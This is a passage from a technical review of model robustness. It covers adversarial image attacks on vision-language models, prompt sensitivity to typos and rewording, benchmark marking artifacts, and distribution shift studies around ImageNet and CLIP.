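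They propose that extra computation at inference time helps more when the model's training data resemble the attacked inputs. On this hypothesis, a model must be robust enough to understand an attacked image and follow instructions about it before reasoning can help.

McDonald and colleagues tested LLaVA models against a white-box attacker that tried to make them name the wrong shape, colour or texture. They added computation by repeating a prompt sentence that stated the right answer. At a perturbation budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the average number of attack steps needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the ordinary model, from 6.7 to 9.2 for the FARE model, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2. At 16/255, which is closer to FARE's training budget, FARE's average rose from 18.8 to 27.2, but with standard errors of about 7.

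The pattern fits the hypothesis, although repeating a sentence is a poor substitute for reasoning. The practical gain is small, because a determined attacker can run thousands of steps.

In a second test, which used Attack-Bard, each model had to describe the picture in detail before choosing a label. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The first three models chose from 30 labels and the last two from 1,000.

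| Model | Unaltered, label only | Unaltered, with reasoning | Attacked, label only | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2 | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 |

On the attacked pictures, only FARE and Delta2 improved by a statistically significant amount at the study's strict 1 per cent level. This is limited evidence that robust models benefit more from reasoning, because FARE gained 9.5 points and ordinary LLaVA 6.5, a difference of only six pictures out of 200. Comparing each model's gains on attacked and unaltered pictures is more informative. The robust models gained about as much from reasoning on both, while the other three gained about five points less on the attacked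 pictures.

McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning barely improved its accuracy on attacked pictures until they retrained its vision encoder with FARE, after which the gain was significant. But encoders trained with a smaller perturbation budget made the model more accurate on attacked pictures from the start, and it then gained less from reasoning. The researchers suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible gain. If so, reasoning may need some initial robustness to help, but its benefit doesn't always grow with robustness.

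All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Jia and colleagues tested newer models in August 2026, but they used different images and a different measure of success, so their results can't show whether reasoning protects the newer models better than it protected o1. Testing that would require running the same model on the same images with different amounts of reasoning.

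## Typos, formatting and rewording

People prompting a language model may misspell words, paste in stray characters or phrase a question in their own way, but they are seldom attacking it. These variations don't change the correct answer, so a robust model should still give it.

Early studies found that models often performed differently when a prompt's formatting or wording changed. In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the separators, capital letters and spacing in prompts could change accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Also in 2024, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this work and cites another study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38 per cent with its worst prompt and about 45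 percentage points more with its best.

Changing one character in a prompt can change a model's score. Prompts often contain a few solved examples before the question, and Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 symbols as the separator between them in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. On the knowledge test MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 29.4 points for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6 per cent with "@" and 33.0 per cent with "?".

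Such gaps are between the extremes. GPT-4o averaged 69.3 per cent over the 30 separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Without the question mark, which accounts for more than half of the variance, the standard deviation would be a little under 6 points. A simple remedy is to state in the prompt which separator is being used. Qwen2.5-7B gained 14.2 points when Su and colleagues did this.

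### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Meta, applied 15 kinds of change to existing tests. Six alter words by adding typos or extra spaces, deleting common words such as "of", or splitting and merging words. Three put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Three add text, such as a persona for the model to adopt or an emotional appeal. In the last three, GPT-4o paraphrases the question.

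They count a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. They used GPT-5 to check this on 2,400 questions with the four riskiest changes: typos, deleted words, split words and merged words. It found five failures (0.2 per cent). For example, deleting "of" or "to" could make the relation between two quantities ambiguous.

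Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94 per cent of cases. But if GPT-5 labelled almost no questions as damaged, most of the remaining 6 per cent must be questions that only the experts labelled as damaged. If the experts were right, a model with 79 per cent accuracy that had to guess among four options on those questions would lose about 3 points because the questions were damaged.

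Romanou and colleagues then separate two reasons why a model's answers vary between right and wrong. Some questions are harder than others, and some get different answers depending on the prompt. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version of the prompt. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The first term is the variance of the questions' average scores, and the second is the average variance within a question. Here is an invented example with four questions, each in four versions.

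| Question | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Reworded | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0 have a variance of 0.15625, which is the part due to difficulty. The last column averages 0.09375, the part due to the prompt. Together they make 0.25, the variance of all 16 entries, so the prompt's share is 37.5 per cent. Yet the model scores 50 per cent on every version. A large prompt share means that individual answers flip between right and wrong, which can happen without any loss of accuracy.

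In the real data, the prompt's share is about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The share is above half on MMLU and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A harsher set of changes would raise these shares.

The measured prompt effects also include some chance variation. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, and with random sampling, the results in rows 2 and 3 of the example could occur even if the wording had no effect. A complete formula has a third term for variation between runs, but one run per prompt is not enough to estimate it, so Romanou and colleagues call the measured prompt effect an upper bound. Running each prompt several times would separate the effect of wording from chance, but would take several times as much computation.

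### Whether frontier models are less sensitive

The table shows how many percentage points five of the eight main models lost on six multiple-choice tests when the prompt contained no solved examples. Romanou and colleagues report the drop under the most harmful change in each group, so their average covers only these worst cases. The last column gives the mean drop over all 15 changes, calculated from their detailed results.

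| Model | Altered words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase | Average of the four | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 | 4.7 |

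Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones. That holds for altered words, where all eight models lost between 6.5 and 9.4 points, but not for the average drops. Claude Opus 4.5's average drop is the smallest, less than a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's, and GPT-5's is in the middle.

Llama 3.1 8B's poor average comes mostly from two changes, quotation marks and an added persona, and when all 15 changes are averaged it does only slightly worse than GPT-5. The uncertainty is also large. When the researchers resampled the six tests, the 95 per cent interval for GPT-5's drop on altered words ran from 4 to 17 points. GPT-5 might also do better with more reasoning. The data support the claim that a frontier model can still have this problem, and they suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 has less of it than most.

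The typos were also much denser than in ordinary careless writing, since each word had a one in two chance of being altered. They lowered Claude's score by 4.3 points, and by about 2 on MMLU. Combining changes lowers scores further, and some pairs reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by up to 45 points.

A single change also altered the models' ranking in 63 per cent of cases, though this figure covers only the six open models and counts even a swap between two adjacent models. Quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt changed the ranking most, and spaces around punctuation changed it least.

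GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both date from 2025. The results can't show whether the models released since then are steadier.

### Wrong answers or rigid marking

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. Two common methods are searching the output for an answer in a fixed format and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options without letting it write anything. Either method can mark a model wrong when it gives, or would give, the correct answer in another form.

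One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and used a language model to judge whether each written answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under probability scoring ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates. The standard deviation was 28 points under probability scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. When four open models were ranked under each template, the average correlation between rankings was 0.30 under probability scoring and 0.92 with the judge.

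For mathematics problems, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge model's. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each answer option by its best paraphrase instead of one fixed wording. On ARC, this narrowed the gaps between languages by 1.5 to 2.5 points.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73 per cent of the questions got the same verdict every time, and 52 per cent on GPQA. The team reads this as evidence of stability, but it also means that for more than a quarter of the questions, and almost half on GPQA, whether the model was marked right depended on the wording. The model always chose its most likely token, so random sampling can't be the main reason the verdicts changed. Such changes may still be rare among individual answers, since if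 each unstable question had just one odd verdict out of 12, these would make up about 2 per cent of all answers.

A model's accuracy can stay the same while its individual answers change, as in the invented example above. Someone comparing models cares mostly about accuracy, while someone who asks one question once cares whether that particular answer is stable.

*Brittlebench* also shows signs of the marking problem. Its models had to put the chosen letter in a special tag, and a program read only the tag. When the prompt included solved examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7 per cent, far below the score expected from guessing. A model that merely misunderstood the questions would do better, so Llama was probably failing to give its answer in a form the program could read.

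Unreadable answers may well explain a good part of Claude's loss of accuracy too. In the main results, typos, deleted words and extra spaces lowered its accuracy by an average of 5.1 points, from 78.6 per cent. In a separate analysis of the same three changes, Romanou and colleagues left out every question for which their program could not extract an answer, and Claude's accuracy fell by 2.8 points, from 92.0 to 89.2 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two analyses weight the tests differently. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the 2.8-point loss only slightly, to 2.4 points.

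Some failures would remain even with better marking. On HumanEval, a programming test, altering words in the prompt cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2 to 0.9 per cent, because the model copied the altered words into its code and the code no longer ran. An answer in the wrong format is also a real failure if another program has to read it.

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions around a question and did not test typos or padding. Paraphrasing was also the mildest change for most models in *Brittlebench*, where seven of the eight lost at most 1.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.7.

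Judge models may themselves be sensitive to rewording. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers should measure this sensitivity before replacing a rigid scoring rule with a judge. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges two equivalent sets of instructions, GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under both sets on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. Ten questions are very few, and choosing the better of two answers is harder than checking one against a known solution. Hua and colleagues found that two different judges gave nearly the same accuracies on ARC-Challenge.

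### Synonyms and medical advice

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of changing vocabulary and changing sentence structure on 23 models. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by 7.72 points on average, and restructuring sentences lowered them by 1.64.

The first figure probably overstates the effect of wording. In the paper's example, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, and the altered version changes this to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory might hesitate too. Replacing a technical term with a synonym can change what a question tests.

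Their medical test avoids some of these difficulties because models answer in their own words. It has 135 questions about 20 patient cases written by physicians. A language model scores the answers against clinical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score by about 1.3 points on average. The largest drop, 4.0 points, came from a Gemma model with only 270 million parameters. GPT-5-mini fell from 39.6 to 37.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 0.1. The drop was statistically significant for nine of the 23 models with synonyms and for five with restructured sentences.

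These losses are small, and larger models didn't consistently lose less. But a doctor can't tell from an average over 20 cases whether rewording one patient's history might change the advice. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), a study of older models, gives an example in which a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, then chose fluid in the lungs after a change in sentence structure. This is a single example, and measuring how often such changes happen would require repeating Hua and colleagues' question-by-question comparison on clinical cases.

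### Training for the same answer

One remedy is to train a model on several phrasings of each instruction, but Sadrieh found that the updates from different phrasings partly conflict. For 57 per cent of the parameters, at least two phrasings produced updates in opposite directions, and averaging the updates cancelled about a fifth of their total size.

If four phrasings would change one parameter by +0.4, +0.3, +0.2 and −0.5, ordinary training applies the average, +0.1. Sadrieh adapts TIES and DARE, two methods developed for merging separately trained models. Both average only the changes in the majority direction, which gives +0.3 here. Before choosing that direction, TIES discards the smallest changes, while DARE discards some at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

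When all of a model's parameters were trainable, this nearly halved the variance between phrasings of the same example, with little loss of accuracy. Adding more phrasings alone raised accuracy most but did not reliably make answers more consistent. Penalising a model when its output probabilities differed between two phrasings produced gains on the training data that did not carry over to the test data.

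The results also help explain why choosing a good prompt is hard. Few templates were best or worst for all examples, and the interaction between template and example accounted for 54 per cent of the variability. A developer who picks the template with the highest average score will therefore still get some answers wrong that another template would have got right.

### How far random noise is a guide

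In image classification, the closest counterpart to typos, formatting changes and rewording is random noise in a picture, since nobody chooses it to cause errors. In both cases, testers can estimate the average harm by sampling changes and counting mistakes. The harm tends to grow with the amount of change. When Romanou and colleagues added more typos, the performance of two large models declined fairly steadily. A good average result doesn't rule out a successful attack in either case.

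The analogy does not extend to the size of a change, because the number of changed characters is a poor guide to the harm, whereas the strength of pixel noise is at least a reasonable one. In the linear classifier described earlier, random changes to the colour values mostly cancel out. Text has no such protection, and one misplaced symbol can affect the whole answer. Putting ten quotation marks around the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points, almost twice the drop caused by typos in about half the words.

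Classifiers also have no formatting to get wrong, so every error is an error about the picture.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, suggest that the difference goes deeper. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and found that, through most of the network, its internal vectors for pictures of the same category moved closer together. In language models with up to 4 billion parameters, the vectors for two prompts with the same meaning moved further apart from layer to layer. If h₀ and h₁ are these vectors and g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct next token, then for small differences, approximately,

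|log p(h₁) − log p(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

A larger distance thus allows a larger difference between the two answers but doesn't guarantee one, because the inequality gives only an upper limit and the approximation becomes unreliable as the distance grows.

The comparison with the classifier is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to the same length before measuring distances, but not the language models' vectors, so some of the growth may only reflect longer vectors. They also made the two prompts' vectors identical at one layer, and sensitivity fell. This only weakly supports their explanation, because removing the difference between two inputs partway through should bring the outputs closer in almost any network.

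## Images unlike the training data

ImageNet made distribution shift easy to study because researchers could collect new pictures of its categories and run existing image classifiers on them.

### The classifier record

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs for ImageNet classifiers. Most classifiers scored about 12 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set, even though Recht's team had followed the original collection process as closely as they could, according to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. People do about equally well on the two sets, so the new photographs aren't simply harder to recognise.

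Other test sets differ from ImageNet more visibly:

- ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet categories.
- ImageNet-R has paintings, patterns and other artistic versions ("renditions") of 200 of the categories.
- ObjectNet has photographs of household objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.
- ImageNet-A has ordinary photographs that its makers selected because a standard network, ResNet-50, mislabelled them.

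Classifiers lose far more accuracy on some shifted test sets than on others. Radford and colleagues report results for a version of EfficientNet that was among the best classifiers of 2020 and was trained on a large collection of pictures besides ImageNet. It correctly labelled 88.3 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures, 80.2 per cent of ImageNetV2's, 68.5 per cent of ObjectNet's and 47.6 per cent of the sketches in ImageNet Sketch. ResNet-101, an older network, makes on average five times as many mistakes on seven shifted test sets as on ImageNet.

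ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, uses corruptions. It takes existing test photographs and adds noise, blur, fog, compression and similar damage at five strengths. Its usual score compares a model's errors with those of a reference network, originally AlexNet from 2012. For one type of corruption c, with E the error rate and the sums running over the strengths s,

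CE_c = Σ E_{c,s}(model) / Σ E_{c,s}(reference).

The mean corruption error is the average of CE_c over all corruption types. A value of 60 per cent means the model makes roughly three errors for every five the reference network makes. But a model can get a low value just by making few errors on undamaged photographs, so the score reflects ordinary accuracy as well as robustness.

In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues studied many ImageNet classifiers and distinguished corruptions, which alter existing pictures, from natural shifts, which come from new ones. They found that techniques that help with corruptions often don't consistently improve performance on natural shifts. A good score on ImageNet-C, which tests corruptions, is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will handle sketches or unusual viewpoints well.

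### A nearly straight line

Theory gives little guidance on how much accuracy a model will lose. The classical results bound the difference between its accuracy on the original distribution P and on the new distribution Q:

|acc_P(f) − acc_Q(f)| ≤ d(P, Q),

where d is a distance between the distributions. Unless d is small, two models with the same accuracy on P could have very different accuracies on Q.

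In practice they seldom do. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on the original test set against its accuracy on a shifted one. On many pairs of test sets, the points lay close to a straight line of the form

Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = a · Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + b,

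where a and b are constants for the pair. Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where improvements are harder to make. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent counts as much as one from 90 to about 93.8 per cent.

For 219 ImageNet models, a straight line relating transformed accuracy on ImageNet to transformed accuracy on ImageNetV2 accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation. The fit was almost as good for satellite pictures taken years after the training data (98.4 per cent, 162 models) and for CIFAR-10 pictures with added fog (99.0 per cent, 790 models). Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more pictures from the same source changed both accuracies but kept the network on the line. Even networks trained on 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 stayed on the line, at the low end.

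Models that score higher on the original test set also score higher on new pictures, so years of work on that test set taught models more than its peculiarities. But models are still much less accurate on the new pictures than on the test set, and better ordinary training raises their accuracy on the new pictures only as much as the linear trend between the two scores predicts.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. With random noise added to CIFAR-10 pictures, the relation was much looser. It also broke down for detecting tumours in breast tissue images when the test images came from a hospital missing from the training data. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50 per cent (no better than guessing) to 95 per cent on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. Anyone planning to use such a model in a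 new hospital would have to test it there, because its accuracy at other hospitals is almost no help in predicting how well it will do.

Pretraining on other data can also move a model off the line that relates accuracy on images like the training data to accuracy on images unlike it. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained only on the wildlife photographs, but pretraining made no such difference for CIFAR-10 or the satellite images.

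### Effective robustness

Because of the line, a higher score on sketches doesn't show that a model copes better with the change to sketches. It may just be a better classifier. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed effective robustness, which compares a model with what the line predicts:

ρ(f) = acc_Q(f) − β(acc_P(f)).

Here β is the line fitted to ordinary models, converted back to percentages. It gives the accuracy on Q expected of a model with f's accuracy on P. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

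CLIP labels 76.2 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures correctly. Ordinary classifiers lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, so one with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score roughly 64 per cent there. CLIP scores 70.1 per cent, giving it an effective robustness of about 6 points.

Effective robustness can mislead when models are inaccurate. Suppose a classifier scores 76 per cent on ImageNet and 64 per cent on ImageNetV2. If it instead guesses at random on half the pictures, its scores fall to about 38 and 32 per cent, because a random guess among 1,000 categories is almost always wrong. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 12 points to 6, even though the classifier has become less accurate on both sets. Fang and colleagues found that some ways of wording CLIP's category names raised its effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would have.

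### How CLIP left the line

CLIP was the first model to rise far above the line on several natural shifts. Radford and colleagues reported that it reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift by up to 75 per cent. If an ordinary classifier lost 40 points on a new test set, a 75 per cent reduction would leave a loss of 10. They compared CLIP with ResNet-101, which has the same accuracy on ImageNet, so higher ImageNet accuracy could not explain CLIP's advantage on the shifted sets.

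CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures and chose among category names written as text. The researchers also fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's image vectors, using ImageNet's training set. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of both versions and of the EfficientNet classifier described above.

| Test set | EfficientNet | CLIP with written names | CLIP fitted to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
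| ImageNet | 88.3 | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 80.2 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 84.9 | 77.2 | 75.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.7 | 88.9 | 84.2 |
| ObjectNet | 68.5 | 72.3 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 47.6 | 60.2 | 57.4 |

The fitted version of CLIP gained 9.2 percentage points on ImageNet, which Radford and colleagues equate to about three years of progress in the field. It also gained on ImageNetV2, the test set most like the original, but lost accuracy on the other four test sets. Almost all of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared, even though its image encoder had not changed. The advantage therefore depends on both the encoder and how people use it. This matters for multimodal models because their developers often train the encoder further.

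Some of CLIP's advantage also comes from being able to change the list of categories. One of the seven shifted test sets, made from YouTube videos, has the category "person", which ImageNet lacks. A classifier with ImageNet's labels got credit for a person if it answered "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver", while CLIP could use the word "person". CLIP scored 95.2 per cent on this set when given the category names as text and 68.7 per cent when fitted to ImageNet's labels, barely above EfficientNet's 67.7. Most of its 27-point lead therefore came from a better list of labels. CLIP stayed ahead of EfficientNet on the sketches and ImageNet-R even after fitting, so its advantage there doesn't come only from the labels.

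### Language or training data

Unlike earlier classifiers, CLIP learned from captions instead of labels and chose among written category names. It also used a different loss function and trained on 400 million pictures from all over the web. Fang and colleagues tried to separate these possible causes of its robustness.

The number of training pictures was the easiest explanation to rule out, because earlier work had shown that adding data from the same source improves a model's accuracy on unfamiliar images only as much as its accuracy on familiar ones would predict. To test the effect of language, the researchers needed pictures with both labels and captions. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written for 463,622 of them. They then trained one set of models on the captions, using CLIP's approach, and another on the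 labels of the same pictures.

The two kinds of model followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP model raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Models that learned from captions alone reached at most about 32 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, so the comparison covers only the lower part of the line.

A second experiment kept the pictures varied but removed most of the language. It used 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, on which CLIP-style training does produce effective robustness. The researchers first trained a network on the pictures without their captions. They then labelled about 1.7 million of the pictures by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet categories, and used these labels to turn the network into an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged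 18.8 per cent on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9 and 19.9 per cent, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

Networks that used loss functions like CLIP's but learned from ImageNet pictures had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training pictures accounts for nearly all of CLIP's gains. Language helped indirectly, because it let OpenAI collect varied pictures without paying people to label them. The experiments support this account well, but they don't show which property of the pictures matters. A model might learn more general features from varied pictures, or it might have seen many pictures like those in the tests.

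### Similar pictures and whole styles

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP does well on unusual images mainly because its training data contains similar ones. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures that others had used to reproduce CLIP. LAION-400M contains exact or near copies of 3.1 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04 per cent for ImageNet's own training set. Such copies seem to improve accuracy. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly labelled up to 69 per cent of sketches with a copy in the training data, but only 35 per cent of those with no close counterpart.

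To find out how much this mattered overall, the team removed duplicates from the collection, added ImageNet's training pictures, and then deleted similar pictures in three steps:

1. For each test picture, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, measuring similarity by the angle between CLIP's image vectors.
2. Delete every web picture that is more similar to the test picture than that one.
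3. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on what remains.

Deleting similar pictures left the web collection no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million of 201 million pictures, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9 to 69.5 per cent. On the other test sets, accuracy changed by less than 1 per cent of its original value.

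The model trained without the similar pictures scores 68.3 per cent on ImageNet, and the line predicts that a model with that score would get about 14 per cent on the sketches. Its effective robustness on the sketches is about 31 points, compared with about 36 before the deletion, so the most similar pictures account for roughly a seventh of the advantage.

However, the method left many drawings in the collection. If the test set contains a sketch of a dog, the method deletes very similar sketches of dogs but keeps sketches of cats and chairs. The researchers noted that a model might combine what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from drawings of other things.

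In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed an entire style of picture from the training data. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. With a strict threshold, they obtained 57 million pictures, almost all of them photographs, and 16 million more, almost all of them drawings, paintings and other renditions. They also removed pictures of the wrong style from the test sets. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, for CLIP models trained on collections of equal size.

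| Training collection (57 million pictures) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The strict threshold also discarded many ambiguous pictures, such as collages, whose absence might have caused the fall. The middle row controls for this. Putting renditions back was enough to restore the score, so the ambiguous pictures can't have been essential. The ratio between the photographs-only model and the random sample was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, so it may hold for larger ones too, though 57 million is only a seventh of what OpenAI used.

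The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible. Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their new classifiers to the older training set and found that at least 6.4 per cent of it still consisted of renditions, compared with at least 7.9 per cent before the deletion. CLIP needs training examples in the same style as a test picture, but they don't have to closely resemble that picture. It can apply what it learned from drawings of cats and chairs to a drawing of a dog, but it does much worse if it was trained on hardly any drawings.

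Training on photographs helps models a little in recognizing drawings. The more photographs a training set contained, the fewer renditions the researchers had to add to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

The 2024 experiment does not explain all of CLIP's gains. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as one trained on the whole web collection. Perhaps it learned something general from varied photographs, or perhaps the web has plenty of photographs with odd viewpoints and backgrounds. Removing such photographs from the training data would be much harder than removing drawings, because it is unclear which ones count as odd.

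Whether a test set is shifted depends on the model's training data. Sketches are a shift for a classifier trained on ImageNet, where at least 0.4 per cent and perhaps 1.2 per cent of the images are renditions such as drawings. They are not really a shift for CLIP, which was trained on images from the web. CLIP is better at labelling drawings, so someone who only needs to do that can ignore the distinction. It matters for pictures that are rare on the web, such as those from a new medical scanner, because CLIP's score on sketches gives little reason to expect it to do well on them.

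### Damaged pictures and multimodal models

Developers train multimodal models on large web collections too, so it is hard to find a natural test set that is certainly unlike their training data. Researchers can instead damage the pictures, as ImageNet-C does. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. It kept the questions the same and applied 42 changes to the pictures at three strengths each, plus seven that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings.

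The main test was a sample of 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench. With undamaged pictures, the nine models in the main comparison answered between 85 and 91 per cent of the questions correctly. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the model families under six of the changes to the pictures.

| Change | Qwen3-VL, mild | medium | strong | InternVL3.5, mild | medium | strong |
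|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling (upsampling) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Most damage to the images lowered the models' scores only slightly. Averaged over all 133 settings, each model lost between about 1.7 and 3.5 points, and about 80 per cent of the results for mild changes fell by at most 1 point. But strong rescaling lowered every model's score by at least 26 points, and one of the Molmo2 models lost 34. Mild glass blur, which looks harmless to a person, lowered scores by about 8 points on average.

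Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models understand meaning well but are fragile when a change disturbs the spatial structure of a picture. They suggest this happens because vision encoders cut a picture into patches, and warping or resampling changes the patterns within each patch. The results for strong changes support this conclusion better than the results for mild ones. Mild rescaling and warping lower scores by a few points at most, and the second most harmful mild change, solarizing, alters tones rather than shapes. Rotation, shearing and changes of perspective also disturb spatial structure, yet none of them is among the five most harmful changes for any model on MMBench.

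Unusually, glass blur does more harm when mild than when strong, in both families. The researchers take this as evidence that what looks worse to people isn't what is worse for a model. But the three settings may not run from weak to strong as intended. Having people answer the same questions about the blurred pictures would help decide between these explanations.

Distracting additions, such as overlaid text, watermarks and borders, lowered scores less than blur or rescaling did. Mild overlaid text lowered the Gemma model's score on MMBench by 2.3 points, and a mild watermark lowered the largest Qwen model's by 1.1. These additions were unrelated to the question, so they are a weaker test than text that suggests a wrong answer.

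With 869 questions, an accuracy near 88 per cent has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Comparing the same questions with and without damage reduces the error when few answers change, but differences below 1 point are still mostly noise. Averaging over nine models doesn't remove this uncertainty, because all nine answered the same questions. The losses of 8 and 30 points are far too large to be due to sampling error.

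### Robustness or ordinary accuracy

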